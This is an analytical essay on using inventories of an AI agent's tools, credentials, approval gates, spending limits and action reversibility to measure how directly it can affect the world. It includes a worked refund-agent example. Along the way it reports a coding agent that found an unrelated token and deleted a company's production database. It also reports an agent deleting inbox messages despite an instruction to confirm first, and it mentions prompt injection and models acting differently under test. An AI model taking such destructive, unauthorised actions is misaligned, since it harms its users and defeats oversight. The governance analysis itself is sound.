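# Tool-access and permission inventories as a measure of how directly an AI agent can affect the world

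## Directness of impact and the case for listing an agent's access

An AI agent is an AI system, usually a language model with supporting software, that takes actions through tools to carry out a task. There are two broad ways to find out how much an agent can affect the world. People can do behavioral testing, where they run the agent on tasks and judge it by what it does. They can also write an inventory of the tools it can call, the passwords and keys it holds, the money it can spend, the computer it runs on, and the actions that need a person's consent first. Inventories are attractive partly because people can write them without running the agent. An inventory serves as a proxy for directness of impact, which is roughly how far a system's actions affect the world with no human in between.

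### How a language model comes to act

A language model by itself produces text. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, divides an agent into four parts: the model; a harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails it operates under; tools, meaning the services and applications it can use; and an environment, meaning the product and computer where the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach from there. In the company's example, a user wants to submit receipts from a business trip. The model can read a photograph of a receipt on its own, but it cannot file the claim unless somebody has connected it to the expense system.

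That connection is a tool, a function that the agent can call to read from, analyze or change something outside the model. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation, the model "never runs anything on its own". It outputs a request, and ordinary software carries out the action, including any transfer of money. The receipt example, with some invented details, shows how this works. A developer gives the model a description of a tool for submitting expenses and of the inputs it takes (amount, vendor, category). The employee asks the agent to submit the hotel bill. The model outputs a structured block of text containing the tool's name and the values (182 dollars, the hotel, lodging). The application around the model reads the block, adds the company's key for the expense system and sends the claim. The expense system returns an error because the bill exceeds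 the nightly cap. The application passes the error back to the model as text, and the model responds, perhaps with another tool call or a question to the employee. This process repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

An inventory of an agent's access must list both its tools and its credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder use a system. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT and a user's Google Drive. The chatbot can access the files if the user enables a dedicated Drive tool, enables a browser and supplies the login, or enables code execution and supplies the right tokens. Someone who looked only for a tool with "Drive" in its name would miss the last two routes.

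An agent's environment can limit its impact. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment that restricts what a program inside it can alter or contact. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents. They placed an agent that has no tools and runs in a container (a common kind of sandbox) at the low end of potential impact, and an agent with unrestricted code execution running directly on the user's machine at the high end. AutoGen's default falls in between because its container keeps the agent from directly altering the host machine but leaves the internet open to it. The word "sandboxed" in an inventory therefore means little unless the inventory also lists what the sandbox blocks.

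Connecting a model to each new data source used to take custom code. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented an open standard (MCP) under which a program called an MCP server offers tools to any agent that supports the protocol. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project put downloads of its main developer kits at close to half a billion a month, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 of the 30 prominent agent products it surveyed support MCP. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires a server that offers tools to answer a "tools/list" request with the name, description and expected inputs of each tool available to the requester. The list may vary with the credentials sent with the request. Part of the inventory therefore already exists in machine-readable form, at least for someone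 who can ask with the agent's own credentials.

### What directness of impact means

The term comes from Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They did not want to treat agency as something a system either has or lacks, so they named four characteristics that tend to increase it, particularly in combination. Directness of impact is the degree to which a system's actions "affect the world without mediation or intervention by a human". The others are:

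- underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without a concrete specification of how to reach it;
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if its makers had built or trained it for one particular quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which its makers designed or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

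Chan and colleagues illustrate directness with a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and compiles the document. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the rest. Other changes are more visible than the increase in directness, since the system reads a great deal and changes almost nothing. Chan and colleagues also discuss factory robots, many of which run for long periods with no operator but affect only the product in front of them. They count these robots as autonomous but without agency, though they consider autonomy the everyday word closest to directness. The two examples suggest that directness depends on both the absence of a human and something of consequence for the system to act on.

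Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, likewise treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree, with no clear line between agents and other AI systems. Its components are the complexity of the goal, the complexity of the environment, adaptability, and independent execution. This seems right as a description but is awkward as the basis for a rule. If duties grow stricter as agenticness rises, an official has to place each product on the scale and defend the placement to a company that would prefer a lower one. Relying on the word "agent" instead does not help much, because its definitions vary. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, compares several of them. Anthropic's covers systems in which language models direct their own processes and tool use, while one from the technology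 news site VentureBeat covers software that can reason and perform specific business tasks, which might include much ordinary office software. Bent wants to replace these definitions with minimum requirements, starting with a measurable effect on the environment.

To decide which products to include, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) used the four characteristics from the 2023 paper and excluded systems without meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, which is a judgment call. Staufer and colleagues set thresholds for the next edition. A product needed write access to a computer, the ability to choose its tools, and the ability to make at least three tool calls in a row by itself. Write access is a crude proxy for the ability to affect the world, but two people who check it will usually get the same answer. Of the four characteristics, directness is the easiest to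 assess this way, because it depends partly on how the system has been configured. Goal-directedness and planning are much harder to determine from a configuration.

### Where the human comes in

A tool list, however, shows only what an agent can access, while directness concerns whether a person has to act between the agent and the effect. Stein sorts tools by "direct impact", meaning whether a tool lets an agent perceive, reason or act. Under that scheme, a tool that sends email is an action tool whether or not somebody has to approve each message. Stein states that an agent's tools do not determine its autonomy, which depends on how people have configured the system.

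Whether an agent needs approval to act can make a large difference, even between products with similar tools. ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's Comet, both in the 2025 index, operate websites on a user's behalf, so a bare tool list would show much the same thing for each, a browser. But at the end of 2025 ChatGPT Agent required the user's approval for sensitive operations such as checkout, while Comet, as Staufer and colleagues describe it, proceeded on its own once the user had started it. The requirement also varies within HubSpot's agents for businesses, where approval is the default but agents that start automatically when some data changes can run without it.

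An inventory that aims to measure directness therefore has to include approval gates, the points at which a human must consent before the system carries out an action. A "tools/list" request does not return them. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human should always be able to deny a tool call, but it leaves the design of that interaction to application developers. The gates are found in the product's settings. Anthropic's consumer products, for example, let users mark each action as always allowed, subject to approval, or blocked. Cihon and colleagues score actions and environment under "impact" and the human in the loop under "oversight", and an inventory would benefit from the same separation.

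A hypothetical case from Shavit and colleagues shows the value of listing an agent's purchasing authority and approval requirements. A user outside Japan asks an assistant to purchase supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The company running the agent could have prevented this by requiring explicit approval, or the user could have done so by withholding purchasing authority. Anyone could have checked beforehand whether the agent had that authority and whether it needed approval to use it. A more reliable model might also have avoided the mistake, but an inventory would not show how reliable the model is. It also would not show how carefully the user reviews approval requests, and Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts.

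### Watching the agent or reading the list

Behavioral testing examines what an agent does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes "assisted evaluations", in which an agent works on tasks with a standby user, human or simulated, who helps on request. The evaluator looks for the least help the agent needs to reach a set pass rate. The paper accepts inspecting an agent's code as an easy first step but objects that this does not capture how agent and user interact. That objection is fair, though the test measures something slightly different from directness. An agent that never needs help may still have to wait for approval before every payment, and nobody may be in a position to stop one that makes mistakes.

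The developed method closest to an inventory is that of Cihon and colleagues, who evaluate an agent by reading the code that runs it, without running the agent. They list the benefits as lower cost, no risk of harm during the evaluation, earlier warning in development, and coverage of large numbers of agents. They also acknowledge that the method misses behavior that emerges only in real settings, the agent's adjustments to what users say, its dependence on outside services, and the feedback loops that start once its actions change its surroundings.

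An inventory is thus a proxy for how directly an agent can affect the world. AI regulation already uses a proxy of this kind in training compute, the number of computational operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. These operations are not dangerous in themselves, but Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend the measure because it tracks risk, is easy to measure, can be verified by outsiders and is hard to circumvent. For an access inventory, these four criteria reduce to three.

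An access inventory has to be checkable, meaning that an outsider can confirm an entry without taking the supplier's word. Entries based on tool labels can fall short of this. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) project warned in a March post that the label is a hint, and a server can mark a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway. The permissions that a credential actually carries, or the network rules around a sandbox, are more reliable evidence.

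The inventory also has to track how direct an agent's impact can be. If one agent's inventory shows more access and fewer gates than another's, the first agent should generally be able to affect more of the world unassisted.

A measure also has to hold up once rules depend on it and companies have a reason to keep the number low. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute does this fairly well, because a developer who uses less of it will generally end up with a less capable model, which lowers the risk. Shortening an inventory may or may not lower the risk. A company that removes a payment tool to escape a rule has given up one way for its agent to pay. If it replaces a dozen narrow tools with a single command line, its list gets shorter, but its agent may well be able to do more.

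### The case for inventories in four premises

Training compute has one more lesson to offer. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that compute stands in for a model's capabilities, which are themselves only an imperfect proxy for risk, and on that ground rejects compute as the basis for high-stakes decisions. An access inventory has the same two-step structure. Somebody who uses one to decide how strictly to regulate an agent infers directness from the list, and then risk from directness. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

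1. Access fixes what an agent can directly do.
2. Access is easier to check than conduct.
3. More access means more risk.
4. The impact worth regulating comes by direct routes.

Using a list of an agent's access to measure how directly it can affect the world rests on the claims that access determines what the agent can do directly and that access is easier to check. The main reason to believe the first claim is that an agent's request remains text unless software carries it out. Stein describes tools as defining an agent's "action space", the set of actions it can take in the world. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes the same point about "affordances", its term for the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, and adds that permissions can narrow what the system does with them. The claim covers only direct action because what an agent may do itself (its permission)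 can be much less than what it can bring about through other programs (its authority).

The argument that an agent's access is easier to check than its behavior rests largely on the weakness of safety evaluations. Staufer and colleagues found safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the underlying model, for only four of the 30 products, and no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries they tried to fill in. Even when tests exist, a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, whereas its credentials give it the same access either way.

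The step from directness to risk needs the other two premises. In the governance framework *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), Khoo, Foo and Lee of Singapore's government technology agency write that systems with more capabilities are "inherently riskier" and need more stringent controls. They define capabilities as the actions a system can execute autonomously with its tools and resources. Stein's explanation for the link is that the underlying model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, while the available tools determine whether that tendency becomes a harmful act. Tools that modify databases and execute code allowed agents in commercial use to delete live databases and expose hundreds of thousands of patient records, whereas an agent with only reasoning tools could at worst have misled its user.

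Misleading a user can also do plenty of harm. Casper and colleagues observe that chatbots often cause harm through people who act on their outputs, for example by deploying malicious code that a model wrote, while an agent can hack a website itself. This establishes a new route to harm, but the case for inventories needs the stronger claim in its last premise, that regulators should worry mostly about the direct route. Without that premise, an inventory could measure directness perfectly and still lead regulators to focus on the wrong systems, because a chatbot with a hundred million users and no tools has an empty inventory.

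## What an inventory records and how its entries are classified

The inventory of an agent that works for a business covers more than its tools. A hypothetical agent that handles refunds for an online shop can read customer records, read and send email, issue refunds of up to $200 each and $5,000 a day in total, and run code in a container with network access. Judging how much it can do without a person would require knowing its tools, its credentials and their scope, its environment, which tools read and which write, its spending limits, which of its actions people can reverse, where a person has to approve, and whether it can start other agents.

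### The fields of an inventory

The tool field shows which kinds of effect an agent can have. The shop's agent has a refund tool, for example, so it can send money to customers without an employee entering the payment. A tool's name shows little about how far its effects extend. "Send email" may cover only customers with an open complaint or anyone with an email address, so the entry also needs to list the inputs the tool accepts.

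The extent of an agent's access often depends on credentials, which can permit more than their owners realize. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to the founder's account, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, the agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The company had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to the rest of the hosting provider's programming interface, including the deletion of stored data. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Abdelwahab on the provider's blog, reproduces the command, a single request with the token attached. An inventory entry that read "token for managing domains" would have described the token's purpose correctly but greatly understated what the agent could do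 with it. An inventory therefore has to record the scope that the service enforces for each credential, and it has to include credentials that nobody meant to give the agent but that sit in files it can read.

The environment field records where an agent's actions can take effect. An entry of "works in staging", meaning a copy of the system that developers use for testing, describes a limit only if the agent's credentials don't work outside that copy. The PocketOS agent had been working in staging, and its mistake should have stayed there. But the provider's tokens worked across environments, as the founder complained in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026), so the mistake destroyed the real database.

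A tool that only reads leaves the world unchanged, but it may still read sensitive data, so an inventory needs to record more than whether a tool reads or writes. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about the permissions they give to coding agents. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files, but 62% would never let an agent see sensitive data. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gives each tool three labels, for the type of action, the sensitivity of the data, and whether the effects stay with the user or extend to other people, money or the physical world. Looking up a bank record is then labelled as a read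 of sensitive financial data. Broad scopes lose most of this detail. When Yan sorted 120 tools into read, write and admin scopes and derived action labels from those scopes, the derived labels fully matched the ones human annotators chose for only 17% of the tools.

Reading can also have effects. To fetch a web page, an agent sends an address to somebody else's server, and it can put a customer's details into that address. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) replayed recorded runs in which an agent had come under simulated attack, and linked the results of 29 of the successful attacks to particular actions. Requiring approval before writes would have stopped the agent at 18 of those actions. Also requiring approval before web requests, once the agent had read any data, would have stopped it at all 29. The second rule does better because it treats a web request as a possible leak,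 which seems right for an agent that holds customer records. For such an agent, "read-only" is an adequate entry only if the inventory also shows where its requests can go.

Unlike most inventory entries, a spending limit puts a number on direct impact. The entry should distinguish limits per transaction from limits per day, since an agent can get around a low limit per transaction by making more transactions. It should also show who enforces the limit. If the payment company enforces a limit of $5,000 per day, it will refuse the twenty-sixth $200 refund whatever the model does. If the $5,000 limit appears only in the agent's instructions, it belongs in a description of the agent's expected behavior, because the model may not follow it.

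Approval gates are the field that bears most closely on directness, and here too an instruction to the model is a poor substitute for enforcement. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then saw it delete messages from her real inbox. Even an enforced gate guarantees only that someone had the chance to refuse. In Yan's own experiment, people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action still let through 40% of those seven. Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval, but people who approve nearly everything may also approve a request they should have refused.

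Gates can also change after an inventory records them. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had partly replaced approval with supervision. An inventory based on the default settings would be wrong for many of them. It should record who can turn a gate off and, ideally, whether they have.

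Finally, an agent that can start other agents makes every other entry uncertain. The new agents may have tools that the first one lacks, or run without its gates. Limits may also multiply. If the shop's limit of $5,000 a day applied to each agent separately, an agent and nine others it started could together spend $50,000 a day. A limit on the shop's payment account would stay at $5,000 however many agents drew on it. People who watch agents at work may not notice the difference. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that nobody can really perceive what subagents are doing.

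### What counts as irreversible

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect at acceptable cost within a stated time. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly classifies an action as irreversible when no compensation for it exists or its cost is prohibitive. The paper traces the idea to database research, where a "saga" is a long transaction that programmers divide into steps, each paired with another step that compensates for it. For instance, a program that books a hotel room can cancel the booking, though it may still owe a fee.

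Waghmare and Sufi turn this into five classes:

- R0, no effect: the action changes nothing outside the agent.
- R1, restorable: the agent's side can put back exactly what was there before.
- R2, compensable: a known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost.
- R3, hard to recover: recovery needs a human, an outside process or an unbounded effort.
- R4, irreversible: nobody can recall the consequence or compensate for it.

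An action is restorable in their sense only if somebody has recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for the agent can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Few everyday actions meet all three conditions.

Gmail users can cancel a sent email for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, depending on their settings, according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. After that, the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* says there is no way to recall the message. Whether the email then counts as irreversible depends on the definition. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes a way to roll back an agent's work on a computer screen, treats an erroneous notification as compensable because the agent can send a cancellation after it. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of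 content to outsiders in R4, since the recipient knows what the message said. Both classifications are reasonable, but for different emails. A second message can correct a wrong delivery date, but it does little when a customer has received another customer's file.

This choice affects published statistics. Anthropic had its own model classify 998,481 tool calls from customers of its public API and reported that only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That share would presumably be lower if a correction counted as compensation. Because the figure is a share of calls, it also gives a lot of weight to long coding sessions with many small file edits. An agent that made a thousand harmless edits and one ruinous payment would still have 99.9% of its actions classified as reversible.

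A deletion can be hard to classify as reversible or irreversible even when a backup exists. In the PocketOS deletion, the backups sat on the same storage volume as the live data, and one command removed both. The provider first indicated that it could not recover anything, but within days it had restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The article also quotes the provider's explanation that the deletion took effect at once because the 48-hour grace period covered only volumes deleted through its website, not those deleted by a program. The provider has since extended the grace period to both routes. Until then, the same deletion was reversible if a person made it through the website but irreversible if an agent made it with a token.

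The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage that also disrupted PocketOS's customers, which were rental businesses, and restoring the data could not undo that disruption. By Waghmare and Sufi's standard, the deletion was R3 at best, because PocketOS could rebuild only part of the data by hand and depended on the provider for the rest.

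Even a good backup in the right place may not be enough if other people have kept working. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, simulated a later edit by somebody else, and then restored the saved copy, which erased the later edit every time. A procedure that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged for a human to resolve when both had changed the same line. The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more legitimate work is likely to have been done since.

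Payments differ mainly in who can help reverse them. If a bank learns of a mistaken transfer quickly, it can ask the receiving bank to return the money, and it may succeed if the money is still there. A cryptocurrency transfer normally has no bank in the middle, so the sender depends on the recipient's goodwill. Stein mentions the smaller number of reversal options as one reason financial regulators worry about agents that pay in cryptocurrency. *Task-State Governance* lists completed financial settlements as irreversible, which would put both kinds of transfer in one class and hide a difference that matters to the person who has lost the money. A reversal can also shift the loss to the bank, if it reimburses its customer and never recovers the payment.

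A published secret fails the third of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions no matter how quickly someone deletes the post. But owners can make some leaked secrets worthless. A company can replace a leaked password, whereas a patient can't replace a medical history. Replacing the password still takes some work and doesn't undo whatever a stranger did with it in the meantime.

A yes or no in the reversibility field therefore omits most of what a reader would want to know. *POLAR* (2026), a method for blocking risky tool calls before they happen, scores reversibility by degree. Each way of undoing an action has a weight *w*. An exact inverse scores *w*, and a compensating action scores *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* is a weight for the loss that remains. An undo that works only under certain conditions scores *w* while the conditions hold and 0 afterwards. With *w* at 1, a compensation with a loss weight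 of 0.1 would score 0.9, and an unsend button with a 30-second window would score 1 after ten seconds and 0 after a minute. The score accounts for time limits and remaining loss but not for who bears that loss. An inventory needs to describe that in words, such as "the account owner can undo a deletion for 48 hours at no charge; customers lose service until then".

*Revisable by Design* makes a stronger claim, that the tool configuration determines how reversible a task is and that people can know this before the agent starts. If so, an inventory could record reversibility in advance, but the cases above count against the claim. A configuration can show that a saved copy will exist and that the agent's owner is allowed to restore it, but not whether a colleague will edit the file in the meantime or whether anyone will notice within 48 hours.

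People may also find this field harder to fill in than the others. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 MCP servers in a draft registry and placed 62% in R0 and 21% in R4. One of them later reviewed a sample of 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 of the reviewed ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. The differences arose partly from assumptions about who might see a change and who could carry out the recovery. Yan's three annotators, working independently, agreed closely on what a tool does, how sensitive its data is and whom it affects, with scores of 0.88 and 0.89 on scales where 1 is perfect agreement. The two exercises used different tools and procedures, so the contrast is only suggestive. But it is probably easier to tell from a tool's description what the tool does than what happens afterwards.

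### The NIST taxonomies

Inventories from different companies are comparable only if they classify their entries the same way. In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gathered about 140 experts to discuss how to classify agent tools. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published that August, offers two taxonomies.

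One scheme sorts tools by function. Perception tools let a model observe its surroundings through databases, monitoring systems, internet search or voice. Reasoning tools help it think, and include planners, calculators, simulations and memory. Action tools affect the environment directly, and NIST divides them into seven types: authentication (logins and wallets), computer use, running code, software extensions such as calendars and social media, physical extensions such as robotic arms, interaction with humans (phone calls, for instance), and interaction with other agents. The scheme is easy to apply to a list of tools, and it separates those that can have a direct effect from those that mostly cannot. But it classes both a calendar and a robotic arm as action tools.

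The other taxonomy crosses what the tools may do with where the agent works:

| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Answering from a fixed set of documents | Using one application through its own interface | Coding agent in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted | Deep research on the web | Browser use | Computer use |

The columns come close to a measure of direct impact. The rows show who might steer the agent. An untrusted environment such as the open web contains text written by strangers, and some of it may be a prompt injection, an instruction planted for an agent to follow. Stein points out that an agent is more likely to encounter such instructions when it has general tools such as web access, and that it can follow them only if it also has tools for acting. An agent in the bottom right corner of the grid meets both conditions. Placing a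 tool on the grid takes more judgment than classifying it under the functional scheme, because the same browser tool is in a trusted environment on a company's internal site and in an untrusted one everywhere else.

The workshop's participants suggested seven ways to organize a taxonomy, and these two taxonomies cover the first two. The others were risk, reliability, modality (whether the agent uses the tool through text, robot commands or some other form), monitoring (how easily people can observe the tool's effects) and autonomy (how far the agent can use the tool without the user stepping in). Reversibility comes under risk, along with the severity of possible harms and whether effects linger or compound. NIST notes that a taxonomy based on risk would depend on the conditions of deployment, which is consistent with the trouble people have with the reversibility field. Some participants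 wanted to combine several axes. That seems unavoidable for directness, since neither published taxonomy has a place for approval gates or spending limits.

### Counting 177,436 tools

Stein applied the functional taxonomy to publicly available MCP tools. Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, then added servers from Smithery, a registry, and from two popular lists. This produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and unstarred projects, then used a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to filter out documentation and unrelated code. This left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools, all dating from between November 2024 and February 2026.

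The same model then classified each tool's direct impact as perception, reasoning or action, based on its name, description and inputs. It also labeled each server narrow-purpose if it gave access to a constrained environment, such as one company's service, or general-purpose if it gave access to something like the web or a whole computer. To check the results, Stein had people with graduate training in machine learning label samples without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on direct impact 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.7, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. On generality, they agreed 72% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.3. People can apparently tell an action tool from a perception tool fairly well, but they often disagree about whether an environment is constrained.

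To see which tools people wanted, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download counts from the two main registries for JavaScript and Python software. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among tools published by registered companies. Perception tools still made up half of all published tools, so counting tools without their downloads would have missed much of the shift. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems. In high-stakes occupations, they tended to cover the less risky tasks. Medical tools, for example, processed images but did not authorize prescriptions.

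Finance was the main exception. Stein counted 47 servers that could carry out payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. The classification behind this count has five levels of payment autonomy: no connection to payments (0), viewing payment information (1), creating a payment request or link (2), paying through a company such as Stripe or PayPal (3), and direct payment with full control, as on a blockchain (4). These levels are close to a ready-made scale of directness for one kind of action, since level 2 still requires somebody else to pay and level 4 doesn't even require a payment company. Human raters agreed with the levels the model assigned 83% of the time (kappa 0.42).

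Stein acknowledges the limits of these data. Downloads record installations but don't show how often agents then called the tools, or whether they did at all. The counts exclude remotely run servers and copies that companies keep on their own systems, so they may mostly reflect what developers were trying out. Download counts exist only for whole servers, so Stein assumed that each installation used every tool on the server once. The top 1% of servers on the JavaScript registry accounted for 79% of downloads, and a wrong label on one of them could shift the totals. The study also omits private tools, so it gives a lower bound on what agents can do. The trend toward action is probably large enough to hold despite these limits. But the figures describe the market, and an auditor assessing one company's agent would still need that agent's own inventory.

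### Why general-purpose tools make a list less informative

A general-purpose tool, such as a browser, a command line or code execution, is one whose possible effects nobody can list in advance. In Stein's data, these tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Low agreement among raters makes the exact figures doubtful, but a large majority of general-purpose server downloads (94%) involved the ability to act. Perception tools stayed almost entirely narrow.

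An entry in a tool list is informative because of what it rules out. If an agent's only tool issues refunds, the reader knows that the agent will not delete databases. A browser rules out very little, because an agent with one may be able to do whatever a person could do on any website where the agent has an account. Stein compares a tool for transferring cryptocurrency, which has clear uses and risks, with a browser, which can download a necessary file or malware.

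Stein's instructions for the classifying model include the example of Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run any command on a computer. Stein rates it 0 on the scale of payment autonomy because it has no payment function. That describes the tool correctly, but on a computer that stores the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, an agent with Desktop Commander could probably send money as directly as one with a level 4 tool. Stein's count of payment servers leaves out this route, and the omission matters more as general-purpose tools spread.

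For general-purpose tools such as a browser or code execution, the useful information is mostly in the inventory's other fields, not the tool field. What an agent can do with a browser depends on which accounts it can log into. What it can do with code execution depends on the files and keys in the container and the network addresses the container may contact. NIST notes that many developers constrain tools that would otherwise be close to unlimited, including code execution. An inventory can still describe an agent with these tools, but compiling it takes more work and technical knowledge than listing tool names, and a mistake in the credential field has larger consequences.

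General tools also make approval gates harder to design. Claude Code's settings can permanently allow or block a specific narrow tool, but the user may need to review each request to use a general tool, such as one that fetches data from websites. Stein expects this review to become arduous and suggests that permissions could depend on the context of a call, with human authentication for consequential actions such as large transfers. Stein also suggests that researchers could track "skills", which are published instructions that show agents how to use general tools for a specific job.

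Agents may also start to write their own tools. The share of new MCP servers that showed signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Those servers appear in the data because people published them, but an agent that can run code could write a tool, use it and discard it. Stein concedes that the method would stop being useful if this became normal. The inventory of a single agent is less exposed to this problem if it lists code execution as a general-purpose tool, because any tool the agent writes still runs in the same container with the same keys.

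### An inventory for the refund agent

The shop's refund agent has both kinds of tool. With a few details filled in, its inventory might look like this:

| Tool | Credential and scope | Read or write | Limit | Approval gate | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up customer records | Database key, read-only, all customers | Read | None | None | Nothing to undo while the data stays in the shop |
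| Read email | Token for the support mailbox | Read | None | None | Nothing to undo |
| Send email | Same token, any recipient | Write | None | None | Nobody, once the message has gone |
| Issue refunds | Payment key, refunds only | Write | $200 each, $5,000 a day | None | The customer, by returning the money |
| Run code | No key of its own | General-purpose | None | None | Depends on the code |

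Two more entries apply to the agent as a whole. The agent runs in a container that prevents it from altering the host machine but lets it connect to any address on the internet. The agent has no tool for starting other agents.

In NIST's functional scheme, the tools for looking up records and reading email are for perception, and the other three are for action. On the permission grid, the agent as a whole belongs near the bottom right corner, with computer use, because anyone can write to the support mailbox, which makes it an untrusted environment, and running code with an open network connection is hardly constrained. An official who looked only at the refund tool might place the agent in the top row, because refunds are a constrained form of writing and the shop controls its own payment system. On Stein's payment scale, the agent would be at level 3 because it pays through an outside company.

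The refund row lets a reader calculate the worst-case loss without a behavioral test. Suppose an employee reviews all refunds at the end of every seventh day and nobody checks them in between. In the worst case, a fault in the model or a prompt injection in a customer's email makes every refund that week wrong. At the maximum of $200 per refund, the agent reaches the $5,000 daily limit after 25 refunds. Over seven days, that is 175 refunds and a loss of 7 × $5,000 = $35,000.

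The worst-case loss depends on the daily limit and on the time until somebody stops the agent. The limit per refund does not affect it. If the shop lowered that limit to $50, the agent would need 100 bad refunds a day to do the same damage, which might make the problem easier to spot, but the worst case would still be $35,000. An approval gate only on refunds above $100 would not change it either, since the agent could still issue fifty refunds of exactly $100 each day. A gate on every refund would reduce the unapproved loss to zero, but an employee would have to respond to 25 or more requests a day. Reviewing refunds daily instead would cut the worst case to $5,000. If the employee found the problem at the weekly review but took two more days to shut the agent off, the worst case would rise to $45,000.

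This is the maximum loss, and it doesn't measure how likely that loss is. The maximum is the same for an agent that makes one mistake a month and an agent that a fraudster has taken over. The shop might recover some of the money if honest customers returned refunds they hadn't requested, but it couldn't rely on that.

The $35,000 also covers only one row of the table. There is no comparable sum for an email that sends one customer's records to another, because the shop would have to put a price on harm to somebody else. The figure also holds only if the payment company enforces the limits and the refund tool is the agent's only way to the shop's money. An agent that can run code, as in the last row, might find another way, as the PocketOS agent did when it came across a forgotten token.

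## Permission and authority: what an agent may touch and what it can bring about

The PocketOS agent deleted a database although it had no tool for doing so. This is a problem for the first premise, that access determines what an agent can directly do, because someone who read only the agent's tool list would not have foreseen the deletion. Computer security researchers have studied the gap between what a program may touch and what it can bring about since the 1970s, and most of their results apply to AI agents.

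### Reading a file without permission to read it

*Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro, defines a program's permissions as the actions it may perform on things it can access directly. The program's authority covers every effect it can cause, whether directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. In the paper's example, a program called Alice has permission to read /etc/passwd, a file that lists the user accounts on a Unix computer, and to send messages to a program called Bob. Bob has no permission to read the file, but if Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read it, and neither program has broken a rule or exploited a bug. Bob's authority depends on both the permissions and Alice's behavior, since a different program in Alice's place might never pass the text on.

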